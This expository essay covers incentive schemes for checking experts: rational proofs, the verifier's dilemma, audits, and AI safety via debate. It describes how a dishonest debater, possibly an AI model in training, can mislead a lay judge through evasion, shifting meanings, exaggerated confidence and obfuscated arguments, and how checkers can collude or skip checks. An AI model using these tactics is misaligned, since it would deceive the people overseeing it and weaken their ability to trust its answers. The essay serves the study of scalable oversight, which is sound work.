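Let *t* be the true fraction of settings that light the lamp. Each setting is equally likely to be drawn, so *t* is also the probability that *y* is 1. Although *t* is a fixed mathematical fact, the random draw makes *y* uncertain, so a proper scoring rule can give the expert the highest expected payment for reporting *t*. Claiming *r* instead lowers the expected payment by (*r* − *t*)² times the maximum.

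For example, suppose there are three switches, and the lamp lights if the first is on and at least one of the others is too. Three of the eight settings light it. If the maximum payment is $100, the expert can expect the following:

| Count the expert states | Payment if the tested setting lights the lamp | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $43.75 | $93.75 | $75.00 |
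| 3 (true) | $60.94 | $85.94 | $76.56 |
| 4 | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| 8 | $100.00 | $0.00 | $37.50 |

The payer's work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, and the expert sends a single number and does no work beyond the counting. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no ordinary one-message proof can do as much. Azar and Micali show that this advantage disappears if the payer and the expert can exchange many messages, because ordinary and rational proofs can then settle exactly the same problems.

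The expert must not know the draw in advance. An expert who knew that the payer would test a setting that lights the lamp could claim that all eight settings light it and collect the full $100. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta studied replacing the payer's random draws with a public formula, so that the expert doesn't have to wait for the draws. They found that two established rational proofs lose their guarantee under this change, because an expert could search for false claims that earn nearly as much as true ones.

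The payer can cheat too. After hearing the true count of 3, a payer saves $25 by choosing a setting that lights the lamp and pretending to have drawn it at random. In *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers*, Inasawa and Yasunaga (2017) constructed a scheme for cases where the payer would break the rules to pay less.

### Small mistakes cost almost nothing

With three switches, a count that is wrong by one costs the expert $1.56 on average. With 20 switches, the same error changes *r* by about one millionth. The Brier rule squares that difference, so the expert loses about one trillionth of the maximum payment. Each additional switch divides the loss by four. For the error to cost the expert $20 with 20 switches, the payer would have to offer a maximum payment of about $22 trillion.

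An expert can therefore skip most of the work. Someone who tries 1,000 settings at random and reports the share that lit the lamp loses at most 2.5 cents of the $100 on average. But the payer could have tried 1,000 settings without help. The payer needed the expert for the exact count, and the scheme pays almost nothing extra for it. Even a tiny error can matter a great deal. If only one setting in a million lights the lamp, an expert who reports that none does is wrong about whether the lamp can light at all.

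Laziness is even more profitable when there are many questions. An expert who always claims that half the settings light the lamp earns $75 a question without looking at the formula, and an expert who counts honestly earns between $75 and $100. If a count takes a day, the lazy expert can answer hundreds of questions in the time the honest one needs to answer one. Raising the payment doesn't help, because it raises both incomes in proportion. Campanelli and Datta mention later schemes that a payer can safely use many times, but only for restricted types of calculation.

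When questions are linked, so that the payer uses the expert's first answer to work out the test for the second, the expert may lie on the first to earn more on the second. Azar and Micali prevent this by making each later payment too small to make up for what the expert would lose by even the slightest earlier lie. With 20 switches, the second question could pay only about a trillionth as much as the first.

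### Making a wrong answer expensive

The *utility gap* of a scheme is the least an expert loses by giving a wrong answer, as a share of the maximum payment. (Some papers use the term for the inverse of this number.) In the counting example with 20 switches, the gap is one part in a trillion. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, looked for schemes with a much larger gap, because an expert who earns only a fraction of a cent more by being honest has little reason to be honest.

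Their basic scheme is easiest to see with a simpler question, whether any setting lights the lamp. An expert who says "no" receives $50. An expert who says "yes" has to name a setting, and receives $100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A wrong answer now costs the expert $50 however many switches there are. Chen and colleagues assume that the payer has too little memory to check the evidence directly, and instead uses a randomised check that passes false evidence at most a third of the time. A false "yes" then earns at most about $33 on average, so it still costs the expert at least about $17 compared with saying "no".

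A large gap is possible only for a narrower range of questions. If an answer depends on ten such yes-or-no questions, the payer can average the ten payments, but a mistake on one of them then costs the expert only a tenth as much. Chen and colleagues prove that a payer with so little memory who hears one message from one expert can't avoid this trade-off. The gap can stay the same size as problems grow only if a fixed number of yes-or-no questions, all chosen in advance, settles every problem of that type. Many optimisation problems meet this condition, but exact counting probably doesn't.

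The payer must also have time to read the whole question. If the payer reads only a small part, the gap shrinks as the question gets longer in every scheme Chen and colleagues knew of, though far more slowly than in the counting example.

### Questioning several experts separately

A payer who hires two experts and keeps them apart can ask about a record too long for anyone to read. The payer asks one expert for several entries in the record and the other for a single entry, without telling either what the other was asked. If their answers conflict, both lose money. The experts can agree on a plan beforehand, but they can't talk once the questions begin.

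*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) studies experts who work as a team and split the total payment in a fixed way. With two experts, a wrong answer can cost the team a fixed share of the payment, even on problems that, under standard assumptions, no rational proof with a single expert can handle. Using more than two experts brings no further benefit.

The same researchers also looked at experts who care only about their own pay. In Chen, McCauley and Singh's *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, an expert called Merlin answers the question and another, Megan, checks the answer. Megan earns more by agreeing with Merlin if he is right and contradicting him if he is wrong. Selfish experts can be more useful than a team when each question depends on the answer to the previous one, because a team may give up some pay on an early question to earn more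 on later ones.

Most of these results ignore the experts' cost of doing the calculation. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) subtracts that cost from the earnings of two experts. The payer in this scheme needs very little computing power, because the payer's work grows only by a small fixed amount when the calculation doubles in length.

### Why a checker stops checking

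A large utility gap doesn't guarantee effort. Suppose it costs the expert $20 to search for a setting that lights the lamp. An expert who searches and finds nothing receives $50, the same as one who says "no" without searching. Finding a setting adds $50, so the search is worthwhile only if the expert thinks there is more than a 40% chance that one exists.

A checker hired to find other people's mistakes is in the same position, and the incentive to check weakens as the experts become more honest. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) study this problem, known as the Verifier's Dilemma, in blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain without a central authority. They assume that a checker reports either "pass" or "fail", that honest work always passes, and that checking costs something. They prove that, under these assumptions, no payment scheme has an equilibrium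 in which the experts are always honest and the checkers always check.

To prove this, suppose such an equilibrium existed. A checker who expects honest work already knows that the result will be "pass". Reporting "pass" without looking earns the same payment and saves the effort of checking. The checker therefore gains by not checking, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't rule out partial honesty. If a check costs $5 and catching a mistake earns $500, checking is worthwhile as long as more than 1% of answers are wrong. A larger reward lowers this threshold but can't reduce it to zero. Zhao and colleagues cite an existing scheme for checking the output of AI models in which some experts cheat and some checkers don't check, each with a constant probability.

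**Planted errors.** The payer can plant wrong answers and reward checkers for finding them. If 10% of the answers are planted errors and finding one earns $60, a checker earns an average of $6 per answer, which covers the $5 cost of checking even if every expert is honest. The theorem no longer applies, because an honest check doesn't always end in "pass". However, the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or checkers will learn to look only for planted ones. Someone also has to decide whether a reported error is genuine.

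**Comparison with other checkers.** Nobody on a blockchain has the authority to make that decision, so Zhao and colleagues combine planted items with a form of peer prediction. The usual logarithmic payments don't work here because they become extremely large when real cheating is extremely rare, so they instead calculate a table of payments that rewards a checker for finding what another checker found.

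In their worked example, checkers verify the training of an AI model by repeating some of its stages. Half the stages contain a planted item, and each checker repeats a random half of the stages, so each finds about half of the planted items. The table gives a checker's average gain after costs, in multiples of the cost of repeating one stage. The last row follows from the payment for two matching reports.

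| What the checker does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Checks honestly and finds nothing | 0.22 |
| Checks honestly and finds a planted item | 0.47 |
| Reports "nothing found" without checking, while the other checks | −0.22 |
| Reports "nothing found" without checking, and so does the other | 2.10 |

Honest checking is an equilibrium as long as less than 4.5% of the work is dishonest, including when none of it is. But two checkers who both do nothing earn far more than two honest ones, as the two physicists did when they both gave the popular intuition. Zhao and colleagues show that a version with many checkers can withstand some collusion, but by their formula, the payments in this example would do so only if colluders made up no more than a little over 1% of the group. A payer who planted the items and knows where they are doesn't need to compare checkers, so two lazy reports earn nothing.

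### How many audits are necessary

Sometimes the payer can establish the truth but wants to do so as rarely as possible. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher can make some of them repeat the exam under supervision. Every student wants a high grade, and the teacher wants the grades to match what the students can do.

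The teacher chooses a cutoff *g*. Anyone who reports a score of *g* or less receives the grade *g* without an audit. The teacher audits a higher report *x* with probability

(*x* − *g*)/(*x* + *f*),

where −*f* is the grade for students caught lying. Honest students receive the grade they reported, audited or not.

Suppose *g* is 0.6 and *f* is 0, so a student caught lying gets nothing. The teacher then audits a third of the students who report 0.9. A student who falsely reports 0.9 keeps that grade two-thirds of the time, for an average of 0.6, which the student could have had without lying. The formula gives the same average for every lie above the cutoff. If the teacher could give cheats a grade of −1, auditing 16% of the students who report 0.9 would be enough.

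The scheme is too generous to weak students, because everyone below the cutoff receives *g*. A lower cutoff makes the grades more accurate but requires more audits. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme offers a better compromise between accuracy and auditing, provided that honesty is always at least as good as lying, honest students never receive less than they deserve, and no grade is below −*f*. Without fines, auditing 20% of students would keep the average overgrading below 5% of the grade if scores were distributed as they are on the SAT, an American college admissions test.

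The audits in this scheme must reveal the truth without error. If a good student can have a bad day, the teacher will sometimes punish an honest one. Meir and colleagues therefore use a scoring rule for audits that are right only on average. This version also suits a physicist who answers a large batch of questions and states what share of the answers is correct. The payer can audit the claim by checking one answer at random:

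- A physicist who claims a share *x* faces an audit with probability *x*.
- Without an audit, the physicist receives 0.25 + *x*.
- With an audit, the physicist receives 1.25 if the checked answer is right and pays a fine of 0.75 if it is wrong.

If the true share is *t*, these payments average 0.25 + *t*² − (*x* − *t*)². The last term is the same penalty as in the counting example, so an honest claim earns the most on average. The scheme also rewards effort. At $100 a unit, a physicist who raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90% and reports it honestly earns an average of $56 more for the batch.

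The payer audits often, though. When a physicist claims a share of 90%, the payer checks an answer in 90% of such batches, because physicists have more reason to fake high claims. If physicists' true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the payer audits half of the batches. Larger fines can reduce overpayment, but Meir and colleagues do not know whether their schemes for unreliable audits are the best possible.

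### Questions that come in testable pieces

The counting scheme works because the question splits into small pieces that the payer can test exactly, and the true answer is the sum of those pieces. A training run also splits into stages that a checker can repeat, and a batch of answers splits into single answers, which the payer can test if they have a way to look up the truth about each one.

Random errors in the tests do little harm if they cancel out, but a consistent bias changes which answer pays best. Suppose 30% of the settings light the lamp, but the payer wrongly sees a light in a tenth of the other cases. The test then comes out positive 37% of the time, so the expert earns the most by claiming 37% instead of 30%. A layperson who judges a claim in physics by how convincing it sounds has this kind of bias.

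Most open questions in physics don't come with a list of pieces that add up to the answer. The payer could instead split the expert's argument into steps and check one at random. But a single wrong step can ruin an argument of 1,000 steps, and a random check has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If the expert loses the whole $100 payment when the payer finds the mistake, the mistake costs the expert 10 cents on average. If a rival expert could spot the wrong step and had something to gain by pointing it out, the payer could use the one check on that step.

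## Physics experts arguing before a lay judge

In their 2018 proposal for training AI models, Irving and colleagues give the expert a rival with a reason to point out mistakes. The two compete for the judge's verdict in a debate:

1. Both experts see the question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the expert who said the most useful true things.
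4. Whatever the winner gains, the loser loses.

In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The experts don't tell the judge about beaches or the weather in August because they don't think those points would change the verdict.

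The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question and judge. This judge can check steps of the argument, so Hörner and Onuchic's proof that a longer debate cannot help the judge does not apply.

### How a judge can settle more than they can check

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can tell whether a single number is prime but has no time to check them all. Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then has to split that half, and so on.

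| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 from 9 to 12, and 1 from 13 to 16 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 from 9 to 10, and 1 from 11 to 12 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 is prime, and 10 is not |

The judge only has to add up Alice's numbers in each round and notice at the end that 9 is 3 × 3. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million takes 20 rounds, and one up to 10^30 takes about 100. Being wrong by one cost the expert almost nothing in the payment scheme for counting switch settings, but here it costs Alice the whole prize, because Bob knows which half to challenge. If her count is right, she can split it truthfully every time, and Bob has no error to find.

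Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is running a simulation for an astronomical number of steps, if each snapshot of it is short enough to read. Another is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

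For the proof, they replace the judge with a quick procedure *H*, which reads the question *q* and the experts' statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and returns 1 if Alice has won. If both experts play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge finds for her. With no statements, the judge can settle only questions they could have answered alone. With one statement from Alice, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in a crossword. Each further statement adds a layer to the formula, and by a textbook theorem, formulas with a moderate number of layers can express every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists widely believe that this class is much larger than the class of problems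 with easily checked answers.

Hubinger explains in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that the theorem means experts who play perfectly will give the right answer. It does not mean that the judge can confirm the answer by reading the debate. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go champions can count the score at the end without being able to judge a single move, and the result is evidence about the opening only because both players were good.

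The judge also has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that debate can settle all the same questions even if the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In one of their schemes, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million steps, each with a yes-or-no result, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob means and three more to check it, which are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs.

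Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with computer programs in all three roles. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, the first to support the correct digit and the second to make the judge choose wrongly. The correct digit won 88.9% of the time when the second program had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for that program. Neither program could lie about a pixel, which made honesty easier to defend than it is in a verbal argument.

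### Physics questions and lay judges

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the physics argued before a judge who did not. One argued honestly throughout for the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

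The 2018 proposal lets both experts defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. The experimenters assigned the honest and dishonest roles because people may tell the truth out of habit. The experiments therefore test whether the honest expert wins, but not whether people would choose to be honest.

The researchers' target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Neither the write-up nor *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 follow-up, gives a final success rate. The evidence that a change to the rules helped is mostly the researchers' own impression of debates they held among themselves.

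The researchers had started with a more conventional experiment. The experts exchanged free text of up to 350 characters at a time, and workers hired online judged the debates from the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a transcript with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the researchers turned to clever, motivated judges who could question the experts and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges did not reliably find the correct answer. The researchers then gave up on statistical comparisons and looked for rules that would put a dishonest expert at an obvious disadvantage.

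Good questions were hard to find because the experts had to be sure of the answer, attentive judges had to get it wrong often, and no single argument could be decisive. The researchers had trouble with a question about the behaviour of a Slinky, a toy spring, because videos show clearly what it does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Later, they also screened the judges, who had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. If the wording of a problem was unclear, the experts could ask a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than the judge and did not see the debate.

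In August 2020 the team posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, an advertisement for outsiders to attack the debate rules. The team also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest experts. If a small pilot found no real weakness in the debates, Barnes expected to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

### Experts who avoid the point

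In the free-text debates, a dishonest expert could avoid answering questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest expert asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest expert asked what "varying" density meant and added a new question to take control of the conversation. Other dishonest experts ignored objections or kept repeating the most appealing part of their case, and judges lost track of which points were still unanswered.

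A more careful judge would not have solved this. As Barnes explained to Filan, if two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson doesn't know which claim to look into. The physicists do know, so the rules should make use of what they know. The researchers therefore replaced free text with a sequence of rounds:

1. Each expert supports their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
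2. Each expert objects to parts of the other's argument, again in no more than 250 characters.
3. Each expert accepts or contests the other's objections.
4. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round.
5. When the experts reach the maximum number of rounds, or no contested objections are left, the judge decides who won the last round. That expert wins the whole debate.

A dishonest expert can no longer win on general impression, because the verdict depends on one narrow claim. Both experts write at the same time, and each must make their own case as well as attack the other's. The researchers had noticed that a dishonest expert who got to frame the problem misleadingly could leave the honest one just pointing out flaws, which was a weak position even when the flaws were real. To be cautious, they let the dishonest expert choose which objection to pursue.

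### Words with two meanings

With so little text, the experts could not say exactly what they meant. The researchers give the example of a dishonest expert who claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four), and that two of the five are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but 5 gets counted twice. If the range excludes 5, it contains only one prime. The dishonest expert would want the range to include 5 when the honest expert questions the count, and to exclude it when the honest expert questions the addition.

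In these debates, the honest expert can ask what a phrase means, but an ordinary phrase in physics may have more meanings than anyone can sort out in 250 characters. The researchers found this with a problem about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest expert argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows.

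Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg takes up 900 millilitres below the waterline both before and after the air escapes. That volume might be 700 millilitres of ice and 200 of air at first, and it is all ice afterwards. The ice sinks lower and displaces more water than before, but the total volume below the waterline stays the same, so nothing spills.

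The argument works only if "the iceberg's displacement" changes its meaning halfway through. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't increase. When the honest expert challenged one half of the argument, the dishonest expert could choose the meaning that made that half true, and the judge, who was concentrating on a single claim, didn't notice the switch. The honest expert could try to explain it, but the explanation was long and didn't reliably work. The judge couldn't simply punish vagueness either, because honest experts are sometimes vague too.

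### Cross-examination

*Cross-examination* keeps a dishonest expert from waiting to see which meaning of a phrase they will need. One expert can ask an earlier copy of the other, taken just after that expert wrote the phrase, what it means. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The judge sees the answer only if the questioner quotes it, so cross-examination takes very little of the judge's time.

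Barnes had first thought of making the experts write down every claim they might need before the debate began, which is impossible because a debate can go in so many directions. She told Filan that the solution came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in theoretical computer science. The solution is easy to carry out with an AI model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can ask the same model the question after removing the later messages from its input.

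In the iceberg debate, the honest expert asks an early copy whether "displacement" covers only the ice or also the air. What happens next depends on the reply:

- **Only the ice.** The honest expert quotes this and attacks the last step. The ice takes up 200 millilitres more than before, but the air takes up 200 less, so the tub does not overflow.
- **The ice and the air.** The honest expert quotes this and attacks the first part of the argument. The air does not sink lower with the ice. It escapes, and the total stays at 900 millilitres.
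- **Neither, or no clear answer.** The honest expert rephrases the question to deal with any reasonable complaint about it, and if the copy is still evasive, shows the judge the evasion.

A copy could also answer at random, hoping to match whatever the dishonest expert says later. The questioner may therefore ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show. If each copy tosses a coin to choose between the two meanings, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2%, so the honest expert will almost always have two contradictory answers to quote.

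A dishonest expert can be consistent and still lose, because the honest expert can predict what the dishonest one will say and choose which part of the argument to attack. This assumes that each expert knows what the other would say. One reader of the write-up objected that even two identical models might each spend their time on their own side and know little about the other side. Irving and colleagues had already proposed addressing this by letting each model read the other's internal calculations from earlier turns.

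Human physicists can't be cross-examined through saved copies, so Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes. In one, an expert who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the point where the phrase in question first came up. The opponent then has to commit to a meaning, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, because an expert who is losing could go back repeatedly.

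The other substitute uses teams of two. An expert who suspects that an opponent has changed their story can call in the opponent's partner, who has read the debate only up to the disputed phrase and answers the same question. The challenger's own partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who had not read the rest. A correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this rule when they published it, and a reader soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that rates its chances below 50% should challenge even if it suspects nothing. In a later version, the partner who has read less of the debate simply answers the question, which gives both members of a team a reason to leave each other clear notes on what they mean.

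Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it.

### True claims that add up to a wrong answer

A dishonest expert can mislead without making a false claim. In the iceberg case, the expert could say that more of the ice is now under water, that ice under water takes up space, and that a tub overflows when the things in it take up more space. These claims are all true, but the expert leaves out that the air has gone. Under the rules so far, the honest expert has to pick one claim to attack, and would fail whichever one they picked.

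Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: given everything the experts have said in that round, which answer is better? The honest expert can make this question the topic of the next round and explain there that the claims leave out the air.

They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, because some claims are hard to call true or false. The standard example is "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. Under the revised rules, each expert answers a question, and the judge decides which answer is better. An expert who is unsure can say so, and can beat a more confident opponent by showing that the confidence is unjustified.

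Barnes told Filan that the new standard has a drawback. An answer can be better because it is more accurate or because choosing it would have better consequences. In American school and university debating, teams sometimes argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts. Barnes doubted that rules could or should exclude such appeals altogether, because people will also want to ask AI models what they ought to do, and the answers to those questions depend partly on consequences. But an expert who can persuade the judge to ignore the instructions can get around every other rule too.

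### Paying to choose the next topic

Somebody has to choose which disagreement the next round is about. The judge could only guess, and if a coin toss decides which expert chooses, a dishonest expert can bring up the same question every time they win the toss. The debate may then never reach a claim that the judge can assess. An expert who has no hope of winning may be happy with a draw, and a method that usually ends in one is useless for training.

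After each round, Barnes and Christiano have both experts say whether they would give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that expert gives up the points and chooses. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose an expert earns 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice they make. An honest expert who needs ten choices to reach the opponent's mistake loses 20 points and ends up 80 ahead. A dishonest expert facing an honest argument has no mistake to reach, however many choices they make, so the points they spend are wasted. They could still spend points just to obstruct the honest expert. If both are always willing to spend points, the honest expert chooses about half the time, so ten useful choices take about 20 rounds, and the dishonest expert also loses about 20 points by obstructing.

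The rule works because each expert knows whether their side of the argument will hold up. But if an honest expert knows that the opponent is wrong and can't find the error, they have to pay for guesses about where it is.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Experts often know only that something is probably true. Suppose the evidence gives a claim a 98% chance of being true. An honest expert says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the expert whose figure is closer to the outcome wins the debate, the dishonest expert wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Training an AI model to win these debates as often as possible would teach it to exaggerate.

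Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the two experts score as follows:

| | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert, 98% | −0.02 | −3.91 | −0.10 |
| Dishonest expert, 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | −0.18 |

The dishonest expert still does better 98% of the time, but only by 0.02 points. In the other 2% of cases the honest expert does better by 5.3 points, so the honest expert does better on average.

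In 2018, Irving and colleagues expected a problem of this kind. A Go player who is behind may start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. An expert who is losing the argument has the same reason to try a lie that will probably fail. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could give graded scores instead of naming a winner.

In a debate, the judge decides whether the claim was true. If the judge can give only a probability, and the experts' scores are averaged using it, the honest expert scores higher than the one who exaggerates only if that probability is below about 99.6%. A judge who rounds 98% up to certainty therefore gives the exaggerating expert the higher score.

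Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what an expert knows. Suppose the dishonest expert's argument needs claims A and B to both be true, and the honest expert knows that exactly one is false but not which. Rating each at 50% suggests a 25% chance that both are true, but they can't both be true. Under the rules, experts therefore give each probability assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest expert gives A a probability of 50%, then gives B a probability of zero, assuming A is true.

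### Why the judge assumes that one expert is honest

The judge is told that one of the experts is perfectly honest. A judge who believes this can rely on any claim that both experts accept, and can decide the debate as soon as one expert is caught lying. That is much easier than comparing two complicated arguments. The assumption is correct in the experiments because the researchers assigned the roles, but two AI models in training might both lie.

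Barnes and colleagues argue that this does no harm, as long as a judge who follows the instructions prefers an honest expert to any dishonest one more than half the time. If your opponent is honest, you win half the time by being honest too, and less than half the time by lying. So neither expert gains by being the only one to lie, and honesty is an equilibrium. If your opponent lies, you can win more than half the time by being honest, so two liars are never in equilibrium, however badly the judge handles debates between them. Peer prediction has no such protection against experts who all give the popular answer.

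When answering honestly takes work, it isn't enough for judges to pick the honest expert over a dishonest one slightly more than half the time. If judges met the 90% target, an expert facing an honest opponent would win 50% of the time by being honest and 10% by lying. If research cost $20, it would be worthwhile for a prize above $50, compared with more than $400 when a lay judge approved or rejected a physicist's answer. If honest experts beat dishonest ones only 60% of the time, the prize would have to be above $200.

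This argument concerns the best strategies, but a model at the start of training is far from using them. Barnes and colleagues worried that the judge might reward only complete honesty. Suppose one model tells five lies in a debate and the other tells three. If the judge's verdict between two liars is more or less random, the second model gets no reward for lying less, so training can't gradually bring the number of lies down to zero. One reader was more hopeful, arguing that the model with more lies is likely to be caught first. That would reward telling fewer lies, but only if judges aren't too strict about errors that don't matter.

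Even if both models learn to be honest, they may not stay that way. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which honest models lose the ability to expose lies, because there are none to expose, and are then beaten by a model that starts lying again. Training against earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this.

Cross-examination raises another difficulty. A dishonest expert wants all their copies to give the same answer without the opponent predicting it, but the opponent is also a copy. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates have to make the same move and all four players think alike. The other team can predict any move that teammates can expect of each other. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium and that training might be unstable as a result. If they were right, some dishonest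 strategy must do at least as well as honesty, because otherwise it would be an equilibrium for both experts to be honest.

The judges' other instructions were also unfinished. When a debate ended because the experts had accepted all the objections, judges were supposed to assume that those objections were probably valid. But a dishonest expert with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better chance, including many that are wrong. The researchers were fairly sure this instruction was incorrect.

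### What separate copies add in theory

Halving a dispute works for a long calculation only if the judge can read a snapshot of the calculation's state. If each snapshot would fill a library, Alice can only summarise the one at the halfway point, and many different snapshots may fit her summary. She can then have one in mind when Bob challenges the first half and a different one when he challenges the second. This is the iceberg trick on a larger scale, and it is why debate without cross-examination cannot go beyond PSPACE.

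With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice made at the start of the debate about single characters in the snapshot. The copies don't know which half he is going to challenge, so Alice is in the same position as if she had written out the whole library in advance. Barnes and colleagues showed that this extends debate to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that someone could check line by line, but which may be exponentially long.

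Suppose a short formula describes a map of 2^100 countries and specifies which of them are neighbours. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the map so that neighbours always differ. Her colouring would have about 10^30 entries, too many for anyone to read, but Bob can question separate copies of Alice that don't hear each other's questions. If she is lying and the copies all have the same colouring in mind, two neighbours in it must have the same colour. Bob asks one copy about the first country and another about the second, and shows the judge that the answers match. A single Alice who heard both questions could have named two different colours. If the copies have no fixed colouring in mind and invent their answers, Bob can ask several of them about a country on which they disagree.

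Payers who question two experts separately about a long record use the same principle, and its power was known long before anyone applied it to AI. *Quantum free games* (2023) recounts that Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that the problems a judge with limited time can settle by questioning experts who cannot talk to each other are exactly those in NEXP. In cross-examination, the separate experts are copies of a single expert.

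All these results assume experts with unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, has to know which of 10^30 countries to ask about, and no real expert could search them all. A reader of Hubinger's post concluded that no machine will ever play such debates perfectly, so proofs about perfect play cannot show that a trained model will be honest. Another replied that it is still useful to know what result training is meant to approach, even if it never fully reaches it. The experts' limits soon mattered in the physics debates, because a dishonest expert could make a long argument that both experts knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error.

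## Wrong arguments whose flaw no expert can find

An honest expert can win a physics debate by leading the judge to the opponent's mistake, but only if the honest expert knows where it is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest expert can often prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long wrong argument whose flaw neither expert can locate. Both experts know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

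Cross-examination doesn't help, because it commits the dishonest expert to a single version of the argument, but the honest expert still can't find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano knew of no rule that would fix the problem. They expected to learn more about it from theory or experiments with AI models than from further debates between people.

As far as the researchers could tell, someone could construct a wrong argument whose flaw no expert could find for every physics question they had used. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. A reader noticed that the honest expert in the ball example had doubted every step equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

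### Knowing that a number has factors without finding them

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that someone made by multiplying two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but showing that the number isn't prime is easy. If *n* is an odd prime, 2^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so we know 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Modern tests refine this idea and work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

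Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor (other than 1) no larger than its square root, so she picks a number *X* below the square root and makes two claims:

1. There is no factor up to *X*.
2. There is no factor between *X* and the square root.

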